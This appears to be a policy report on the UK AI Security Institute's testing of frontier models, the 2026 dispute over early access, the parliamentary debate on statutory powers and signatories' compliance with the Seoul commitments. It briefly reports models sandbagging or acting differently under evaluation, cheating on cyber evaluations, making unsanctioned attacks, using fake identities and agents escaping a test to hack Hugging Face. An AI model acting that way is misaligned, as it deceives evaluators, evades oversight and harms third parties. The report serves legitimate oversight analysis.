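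That access is the best argument that AISI made a difference. OpenAI says it let AISI find failures that would have been much harder to find without it or without AISI's expertise. Without AISI, some of these weaknesses would probably have stayed in the products longer, perhaps until someone with worse intentions found them. But the safeguards existed because of OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI would have tested them even without AISI.

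In its account, OpenAI does not say how serious each weakness was, how many it fixed before the July launch, or whether every report led to a change. It also does not mention any disagreements with AISI, though some would normally arise in three months of weekly meetings about faults in its work.

### Whether a finding has ever stopped a release

In their accounts of working with AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic describe repairs, retraining and redesign, but neither mentions delaying, restricting or cancelling a launch because of something AISI found. Beaumont's list of the institute's ten main achievements in 2025 does not mention such a launch either, although a postponement would have been the most impressive item on it. Anthropic did switch off two models in June 2026, but because of American licensing rules.

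A company might delay a product by a few days to fix a flaw and never tell anyone. Such delays may be fairly common, since fixing a weakness before launch takes time, but the public record can't confirm or rule this out.

According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and addressed the specific attacks that AISI had reported on GPT-5.6, then released the model. AISI expected further testing to find similar methods, but OpenAI treated the findings as a list of repairs and did not delay the launch once it had made them.

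OpenAI describes its 2025 arrangement with AISI as continuous work to improve safeguards, separate from any individual launch, and argues that this achieves more than one-off tests. The arrangement was never meant to decide whether a model could launch. METR's experience with GPT-5 supports that argument on timing. METR spent three weeks testing whether the model could act dangerously on its own. OpenAI reports in the system card that, according to METR, the best time to address a significant risk would already have passed if the tests had found one. AISI began work on the safeguards two months before one launch and three before the other, early enough for OpenAI to change them.

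The drawback is that UK AISI never passes or fails a model. It describes its role in this area as being to "support" companies' decisions on safety, which is accurate on the evidence so far. British testing has made some models harder to misuse, but there is no public sign that it has determined whether or when anyone could use them.

### What the testers cannot see

AISI acknowledges several limits on its results. One is that its tests may underestimate what models can do, because performance also depends on the software around the model. In one experiment, two weeks of improving a model's tools and instructions raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Criminals and companies can make similar improvements after a model is released.

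A successful jailbreak also does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. The Trends Report measures whether a model answers a forbidden request, but not whether the answer is correct or whether a beginner could use it. AISI's tests do not capture everything that determines how much harm a model does.

A model could also deliberately do badly in a test, which is known as sandbagging. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, although some models behaved differently when they detected that they were being evaluated. It acknowledges that its monitors could miss some sandbagging. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes high scores, as well as low ones, harder to trust.

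Some blind spots arise because testers depend on the companies for the model version and documents they study. For example, part of METR's conclusion about GPT-5 relied on assurances from OpenAI, including one that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR could not check some of these assurances itself, and a government tester without legal powers would be in much the same position.

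### The objection to private reports

AISI sends its findings on safeguards to the developer, so the developer largely controls what the public learns. In the GPT-5 case, for example, the details come from OpenAI, including the description of what AISI thought of the result. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had deep access and refers readers to the companies' websites for the rest. The ChatGPT Agent system card is a public summary of an internal report on safeguards. OpenAI removed details that might help attackers, and readers have to trust that it removed nothing else.

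A critical review of that system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, similarly argues that OpenAI's standard for security controls is so vague that an outsider could not disprove a claim to have met it. Nor could an outsider disprove a company's statement that it has "strengthened" its safeguards, unless somebody independent publishes a measurement.

AISI does publish some of these, but the Trends Report omits company names because AISI meant it to show general trends, not to compare developers. The report shows that some companies' safeguards are far weaker than others', but customers can't use it to tell which of two products has the stronger safeguards, and the companies with weak ones face little public pressure.

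There is still a strong case for keeping findings private. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can follow a published jailbreak, and security researchers have long given software makers time to fix a flaw before announcing it. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far that practice could apply to AI. Privacy also helps AISI get access. OpenAI would be unlikely to show its monitors' reasoning to a body that might publish it, and without that access AISI would presumably find less.

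UK AISI has published some unflattering findings. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It has also published cyber results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies sometimes disclose bad news themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

These replies justify keeping the method of an attack secret, and keeping the whole finding secret until there is a fix. But they do not explain why AISI could not later publish, for each model, how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the company had fixed by the launch, and how long an expert needed to break the final version. None of those numbers would help an attacker much. Publishing them might lose AISI some of the companies' goodwill, which it has reason to protect because it has no legal right of access to their models.

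## September 2026: British testers lose and regain early access

In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting AISI test it first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The White House dropped the request in October. Britain had no legal way of getting the models in the meantime, and Parliament was already arguing over whether Britain should have one.

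### Anthropic keeps back Mythos 5.1

As recently as June, ministers had cited early access as a British strength. One told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. On 1 September Anthropic released new versions of both. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the new Mythos, version 5.1, has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners in the company's Project Glasswing.

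About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the newspaper's sources described concern inside Whitehall and AISI. Those sources were unnamed, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

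This seems to be the first known case of a company keeping a major model from AISI before launch since Anthropic began submitting models in mid-2024. The Financial Times called it the first time any company had done so, and IT Pro made the narrower claim that it was a first for Anthropic. Both claims are too strong, because Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024 without giving AISI time to test it.

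Within days, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security".

### The White House request

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released its new GPT-6 models on 22 September. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

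A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said it was reasonable to ask this of the two companies "because they're American companies", and that this was already the policy for every new frontier model. Neither official was named, and the request itself has not been published. Still, officials from two governments with different interests agreed that it was made, which is fairly good evidence. Other coverage added little. For instance, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) is a Reuters summary of Politico's story.

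The security argument has some force. A model that is good at finding holes in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet patched them, and each extra organisation that holds the model could leak it. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as American ones, so if AISI has to wait, Britain learns later how the model could be used against its own systems.

The request had a precedent in June, when the same White House office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on a single unnamed source, described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That month President Trump also signed an executive order asking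 companies for early access to their models, on terms he presented as voluntary. In the view of The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a scheme called Gold Eagle then turned the request into something closer to government control over who gets access.

None of this had necessarily shut AISI out. It attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6 in several rounds before that model's launch, despite the White House's limits on the release. Under the policy the American official described, Washington would examine models first and its partners afterwards. Whether AISI could still test a model before release would then depend on how long the company waited to launch it after the American review, and a company in a hurry might not wait at all.

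### Which models the companies withheld

Mythos 5.1 is the only clear case. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic within the month. The second could be Claude Opus 5.5, released two days before Politico's story. Kelly may also have counted Mythos 5.1 twice, since Stan, in describing that story, gives Mythos 5.1 as the evidence that Anthropic had gone along with the request.

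There is even less evidence about OpenAI. Politico reported that the White House had made the request to OpenAI, but not that the company had complied. AISI published findings on GPT-6 Astra in September, so it had some access to the model by then, but that access could have begun either before or after the public launch.

The companies said very little. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Anthropic came closest to explaining in its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, which Stan quotes. The announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

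### Whether Washington was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1

When the Mythos story broke, nobody had reported a White House request, and Anthropic had another possible motive for withholding the model. In July AISI had found an earlier version, Mythos 5, using fake identities in a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) paired the withholding with that finding in its headline but noted that Anthropic had not linked them.

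Retaliation is a weak explanation. Anthropic had received unwelcome findings from AISI since 2024 and kept sending it models. The stronger evidence is that the launch announcement excluded every foreign organisation, not only AISI. At about the same time, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. That fits a restriction on sending the newest model abroad much better than it fits retaliation against AISI.

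American pressure is therefore the more likely cause, and Politico's reporters made the same connection. But the date of the request is not public, so it may have come after Anthropic decided to leave AISI out. The company might have been following the approval system that developed over the summer, or it might have excluded AISI without being asked because it expected an objection. It had good reason to be careful after the Commerce Department's licensing order in June.

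### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep that access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

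| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test | Unnamed sources, then an acknowledgement by AISI's director |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases new GPT-6 models | Public launches |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | An unnamed American official; an unnamed British official the next day |
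| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed the request | Newspaper report |
| 12 October | Narayan confirms that early testing will continue | On the record |

The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 instead gives 40 days, which is probably the better measure of how long AISI had problems with access.

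The reason Washington changed its mind is less clear. The Telegraph said that Narayan had lobbied for the change, while Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. Stan's account quotes no American official on the reasons. The Americans may simply have finished the checks they wanted to make first, in which case the hold would have ended without any lobbying. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, rightly called the outcome a big win for Britain, but it is harder to say how much Britain did to bring it about.

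Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be cautious. A day later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the American administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

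### A voluntary arrangement under pressure from the home government

The White House appears to have made a request rather than given an order, and Anthropic seems to have agreed. Washington had shown in June what it could do to a company that displeased it. Britain could offer useful test results and a good working relationship, but it had nothing to threaten Anthropic with. As a San Francisco company, Anthropic was always likely to put Washington first, even if its staff valued AISI's work.

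In doing so, Anthropic broke none of its published promises. Its memorandum with the British government does not entitle AISI to any particular model, and an American review followed by sharing with partners is close to what the Bletchley Park statement describes. But Anthropic did depart from a practice it had followed for more than two years, which ministers had come to speak of as if it were an entitlement.

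The episode did not test Google DeepMind's promise of "priority" access, because the reports of the White House request name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has also agreed to American reviews before release, so it might have made the same choice.

The reversal, however, is evidence that the arrangement is sturdier than its legal status suggests. British ministers got early testing back within weeks and without a statute, from an administration that had shown little interest in international work on AI safety. Neither company is reported to have used the interruption as an excuse to end its work with AISI, although it would have been an easy time to do so if they had regarded testing as a burden. The arrangement still depends on the companies wanting it, and it fails when Washington objects.

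In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI should prove its worth beyond its relationships with frontier labs, because a way of working that revolves around early access was under threat. AISI already does some work that does not depend on permission, such as testing models with downloadable weights, but it could not have learned much about Mythos 5.1 from that work.

### Why Britain could not demand the models

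The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Labour won that year's election, but more than two years later Britain still had no law specific to frontier AI, and no existing rule gave AISI the right to see a model.

Pressure for one was building before the White House story broke. In July OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights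 called for immediate action on regulation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September, the day before Politico's report. He said ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a law possible but did not promise one.

Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. The day after Narayan announced the reversal, the committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including how they worked with AISI. It had just heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials gave evidence last.

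The committee published its findings on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs praised AISI as a centre of expertise and listed ten gaps in the British system around it. One is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". They wrote that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee three things:

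- access to new models before release
- disclosure of incidents
- action when a company's assessment of safety differs from the public one

The events of September were an example of the access problem. The committee listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap because it would remain even if AISI got access to every model on time. It also wanted independent checks of companies' safety claims and compulsory reporting of incidents.

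### The argument over compulsory testing

Before September, ministers had given their main reasons for relying on voluntary testing. One was that Britain already regulates AI where people use it. When asked in the Commons on 20 May whether voluntary commitments were insufficient, a minister pointed to existing rules at the "point of use" and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief, which carries debate transcripts. In the Lords in June, the government also preferred to leave decisions to sector regulators.

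This works reasonably well for a bank that uses a chatbot to assess loans, because the financial regulator understands lending and can question the bank, but badly for a model that can find thousands of security holes, where the danger comes from the model itself and the user may be a criminal abroad. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the related objection that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. In the committee's view, responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

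Another reason is that static regulation may not suit a technology that changes so quickly, as a government witness argued in evidence published by UK Parliament. The witness preferred to build expertise in the public sector, above all in AISI, and to act fast when things went wrong. This objection is serious if a law specifies the tests, since AISI itself had to change its methods repeatedly between 2024 and 2026. It is much weaker against a law that simply allows AISI to examine a model before its release and leaves the methods to the institute.

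The voluntary system had also delivered more than a sceptic would have predicted in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI deeper access than a cautious lawyer would allow if the law required only a minimum. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* contrasts the British approach with the European Union's AI Act, which critics consider burdensome. Compulsion could make the companies more guarded and might complicate the institute's diplomatic role. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

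Supporters of a law reply that the stakes have changed. According to oliritchie, the case for regulating models in 2024 relied on capabilities that might arrive one day, and Mythos showed that they had arrived. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated. If so, an arrangement that gives testers less access at Washington's request fails just when they need more.

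How much a British law would have helped in September depends on the model. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. The law would have had more effect on models sold to British customers, which is most of them. A company whose British legal duty conflicted with an American request would have had to choose between offending Washington and giving up British sales. It might well have sided with Washington, but it could also have cited the law when asking for an exemption, which it cannot do with a voluntary agreement.

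AISI added to the pressure at the end of November, though on broader grounds than its own access. On 29 November, its directors wrote to the prime minister about the speed of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read out parts of the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable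 proof that the methods would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham answered with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Independent verification would involve outside experts checking whether developers were managing risks effectively, possibly from inside the labs. That is more than AISI has now, and it would require either the companies' agreement or a law. Burnham did not choose between the two. When Byrne asked whether the labs would go along with the principles, Burnham said he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

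He presented the principles as the start of a discussion for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, not as the outline of a bill. The committee has also asked for evidence on a global convention. An agreement that included the United States would solve the jurisdiction problem, because the US government can require American labs to admit foreign testers. But the US government would have to consent, and it had previously asked those labs to make AISI wait.

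## Seoul, 2024: which companies published a safety framework, and when

In Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea got companies to promise to publish safety frameworks by a deadline in February 2025, which is easier to check than a promise to give access to models. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, three already had a framework, and seven more published one before the deadline. Nvidia published its framework at about the time of the deadline. xAI published a draft by the deadline and a finished version six months later. The other eight had not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025, although two of them, IBM and Samsung, had produced documents that they linked to their Seoul promises.

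### What the companies signed

The text of the Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies manage the risks of their frontier models. They assess each model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one. The second is accountability. Companies assign internal roles and enough resources to carry this out. The third is transparency. Companies tell the public how they are applying the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. They also explain what part outsiders play, if any.

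The paragraph on thresholds is the most demanding. Companies have to explain how they chose each threshold, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and monitor how close their models are to posing such a risk. According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or where people use the model.

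In the extreme case, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the strongest promise in the text because it covers building a model as well as releasing it. But it commits a company to very little if the company sets vague thresholds.

Only the duty to publish a framework has a deadline, which is the next summit in France. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that this summit took place in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The first signatories therefore had a little under nine months.

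The Seoul commitments took inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. These three companies had therefore met the main duty before they signed.

Because the dispute over early access after Bletchley was still unresolved, Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary promises were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to the magazine's article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

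### The 20 signatories

The UK government added companies to its official list of 16 on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. METR counts four later signatories. Comparing its lists with the original 16 names shows that they are 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. They may have agreed some time before the government listed them.

METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's safety framework to September 2023 and lists eight later versions, the newest from 2026. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025, and Meta (2025) described it as in line with its Seoul commitment. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2024 for the framework of Naver, a Korean internet company. Naver's framework must have come out after the summit, because METR found that only three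 of the original 16 signatories had released detailed policies before they signed.

The evidence for other companies' dates is less direct. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cites the Seoul commitments in a footnote, and its file name ends in "2-7 final 2-9", probably meaning 7 and 9 February. The web address of the framework from G42, an Emirati company, appears to include an upload date of 6 February, and the address of Cohere's includes "february-2025". METR seems to list the frameworks in order of publication. If so, Microsoft's came between Cohere's and Amazon's, Magic's came out in 2024, and Nvidia's came after xAI's draft of 10 February, though Nvidia's exact date is unclear.

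| Company | First framework, or nearest document | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Before Seoul | METR |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Before Seoul | *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 2024, before the summit | Before Seoul | METR |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Probably 2024 | Between Seoul and the deadline | METR |
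| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Between Seoul and the deadline | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Between Seoul and the deadline | AGORA |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 | Between Seoul and the deadline | METR |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Probably just before the deadline | METR |
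| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Probably just before the deadline | METR |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Probably just before the deadline | Amazon |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Close to the deadline, possibly late | METR |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 (draft in February) | After the deadline | xAI |
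| IBM | Summary of existing practices | 7 February 2025 | Partial document only | IBM |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Partial document only | Samsung |
| 01.AI | None | – | None by December 2025 | METR |
| Inflection AI | None | – | None by December 2025 | METR |
| MiniMax | None | – | None by December 2025 | METR |
| Mistral AI | None | – | None by December 2025 | METR |
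| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | None by December 2025 | METR |
| Zhipu AI | None | – | None by December 2025 | METR |

At least five companies published a safety framework in the last week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the summit influenced at least their timing.

Nine of the 11 American signatories, counting xAI, now have a framework, while IBM and Inflection do not. Only three of the other nine signatories have one: Cohere of Canada, Naver and G42. The French company Mistral did not publish one, even though the deadline was a summit in Paris.

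### xAI's draft and its final version

xAI's draft seems to have come out on the first day of the Paris summit. One copy has 10 February in its file name and another copy from xAI (2025) has 20 February, but the earlier date fits better with what followed. The company promised an updated version within three months, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, gives the resulting deadline as 10 May.

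The draft covered the right subjects, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. But xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover any version of the company's chatbot, Grok, that people could use. Its table of six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills also left each limit as "X%", with an example figure beside it. The example for a test of practical virology was 15%, when expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and the best AI models scored 35.4%. The company intended to choose the tests and set the real limits in a later version.

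xAI then missed its own deadline, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which grades companies on safety, was still urging xAI to improve its "current draft".

The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025. In it xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

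- It must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

The second figure had appeared in the draft as an example. xAI kept most of the draft's tests of dangerous knowledge and skills but set no thresholds for them, saying it planned to add them later. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework would do little to reduce risk, though it at least had thresholds that applied to current models.

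The table above dates xAI's framework to August rather than to the February draft. The companies had promised to use their frameworks to demonstrate how they were developing and releasing frontier models responsibly. The draft could not do that, because its thresholds were blank and it covered none of xAI's existing models. It did deal with severe risks, xAI published it by the deadline, and the Seoul text allows a company's approach to change, but I don't think that is enough to count it as on time.

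xAI has since rewritten its framework to fit legal and regulatory texts. In the December 2025 version, the company states that it complies with California's law on frontier AI (xAI, 2025). In the latest version, effective 30 June 2026, it takes its main risk categories from the European Union's code of practice (xAI, 2026).

### IBM and Samsung

IBM responded three days before the summit with a blog post, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025). In it, IBM describes how it already governed its AI and argues that this "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The post refers readers to an October 2024 guide to IBM's Granite models, which covers preparing data, training, checking for weaknesses and gathering feedback. In the post, IBM does not set a threshold for severe risk or say when it would stop work on a model.

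Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung tests its models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and a red team attacks them in an isolated environment. When testers find a weakness, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. These precautions are sensible for consumer devices, but the document has no thresholds for severe risks and no promise to halt development or deployment.

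Samsung reports on its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, that it joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing this framework. This is probably the pledge that The Korea Times (2024) reported from a separate forum in Seoul the day after companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The newspaper described the pledge as aligned with those commitments, but it was a separate agreement. Samsung is also on the official list for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and meeting the business pledge does not fulfill them.

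METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* leaves both companies out of its count of published frameworks but mentions their documents separately. That seems right, because neither company produced the framework for severe risks that it had promised, though both responded to the deadline and six others did not.

### Companies that may have had no frontier model

Some of the missing companies could argue that they had nothing to report. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and few of the 20 signatories have ever had such a model.

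Inflection is the clearest example. Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, moved away from training the largest models in early 2025. Samsung could make a similar argument about its models for phones, and IBM about its models for business customers.

This is a reasonable excuse for not having detailed thresholds and tests, but a poor one for publishing nothing. The text names the companies and commits all of them to publish a framework, with no exemption for those that fall behind. Inflection signed two months after losing most of its staff, so it knew its position. Naver, G42 and Cohere were not among the leading developers either, and they published. METR offers a sample framework for companies whose models have not reached the frontier. A page or two on what the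 company would do if it built a more capable model would have shown good faith.

The excuse is also weaker for Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax, which kept releasing large general-purpose models. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Seventeen Chinese developers later made promises in China similar to the Seoul commitments, including to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models can do. Those promises do not replace a company's own published framework.

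A company might also have a framework that the public cannot see. Signatories to the European code of practice have to give one to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). That would be useful to European regulators, but the companies promised at Seoul to publish their frameworks.

METR's full tally dates from December 2025, so some of the six companies listed as having no framework may have published one during 2026.

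### Why published counts differ

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published the first and lowest count on 19 February 2025. It announced that ten of 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise, and it gave six of them an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the results of the group's tracker as six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six that fell short. A month after the group's announcement, METR counted 12 published frameworks among 20 signatories.

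These figures can be reconciled. Two of METR's 12 frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the 16 companies that The Midas Project graded. That leaves ten, which matches The Midas Project's total of six full and four partial cases. The two groups probably saw much the same documents but applied different tests. METR checked whether a framework existed, and included xAI's while marking it as a draft. The Midas Project also checked whether the document contained everything the company had promised, and counted xAI and Meta among those that fell short.

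The second question requires judgement. METR's comparison found that Meta's framework sets thresholds and states conditions for halting both development and release, so The Midas Project must have objected to something else or set a higher standard.

Later counts mostly follow METR's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported in November 2025 that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not honoured the commitment. It counts IBM and Samsung among the eight. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks between 8% and 34% against risk-management standards from other dangerous industries.

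Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for a different count of 12, the companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. These cannot be the same 12 companies as on METR's list, because Magic's and Naver's frameworks appear to date from 2024 and METR records no updates to them.

The table shows the same record counted under several rules. The last row counts only frameworks that METR says contain the central elements of the Seoul text: thresholds, a condition for halting release and a condition for halting development. These frameworks are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

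| What counts as meeting the promise | Date of count | Signatories included | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part of the promise, as judged by The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| A finished framework by the deadline | February 2025 | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| A finished framework by the deadline | February 2025 | 20 | 10 or 11, depending on Nvidia (50–55%) |
| A framework, including xAI's draft (METR) | March 2025 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
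| A finished framework, however late | December 2025 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Any related document, including IBM's and Samsung's | December 2025 | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| A framework with thresholds and both halting conditions | December 2025 | 20 | 6 (30%) |

The fairest measure of formal compliance is probably the number of companies that had a finished framework by the deadline, which was 10 or 11 of 20. This is slightly unfair to 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined the official list very late. The usual figure of 12 became accurate only in August 2025, when xAI finished its framework. Both figures give Cohere, a business software supplier, the same weight as OpenAI. Four of the five best-known frontier labs met the deadline, and the fifth, xAI, was late.

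## After Seoul: whether conduct matched the frameworks

Half of the 12 safety frameworks that signatories had published by December 2025 lack a threshold or a promise to halt. Even the better ones contain enough loose wording that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had broken them.

In the clearest lapses, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model in 2025 before publishing the results of their safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Neither host government is known to have called any of this a breach.

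### What the frameworks contain

METR checked the 12 frameworks for elements similar to those the Seoul text requires. All 12 describe measures against misuse of a released model and mention some kind of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

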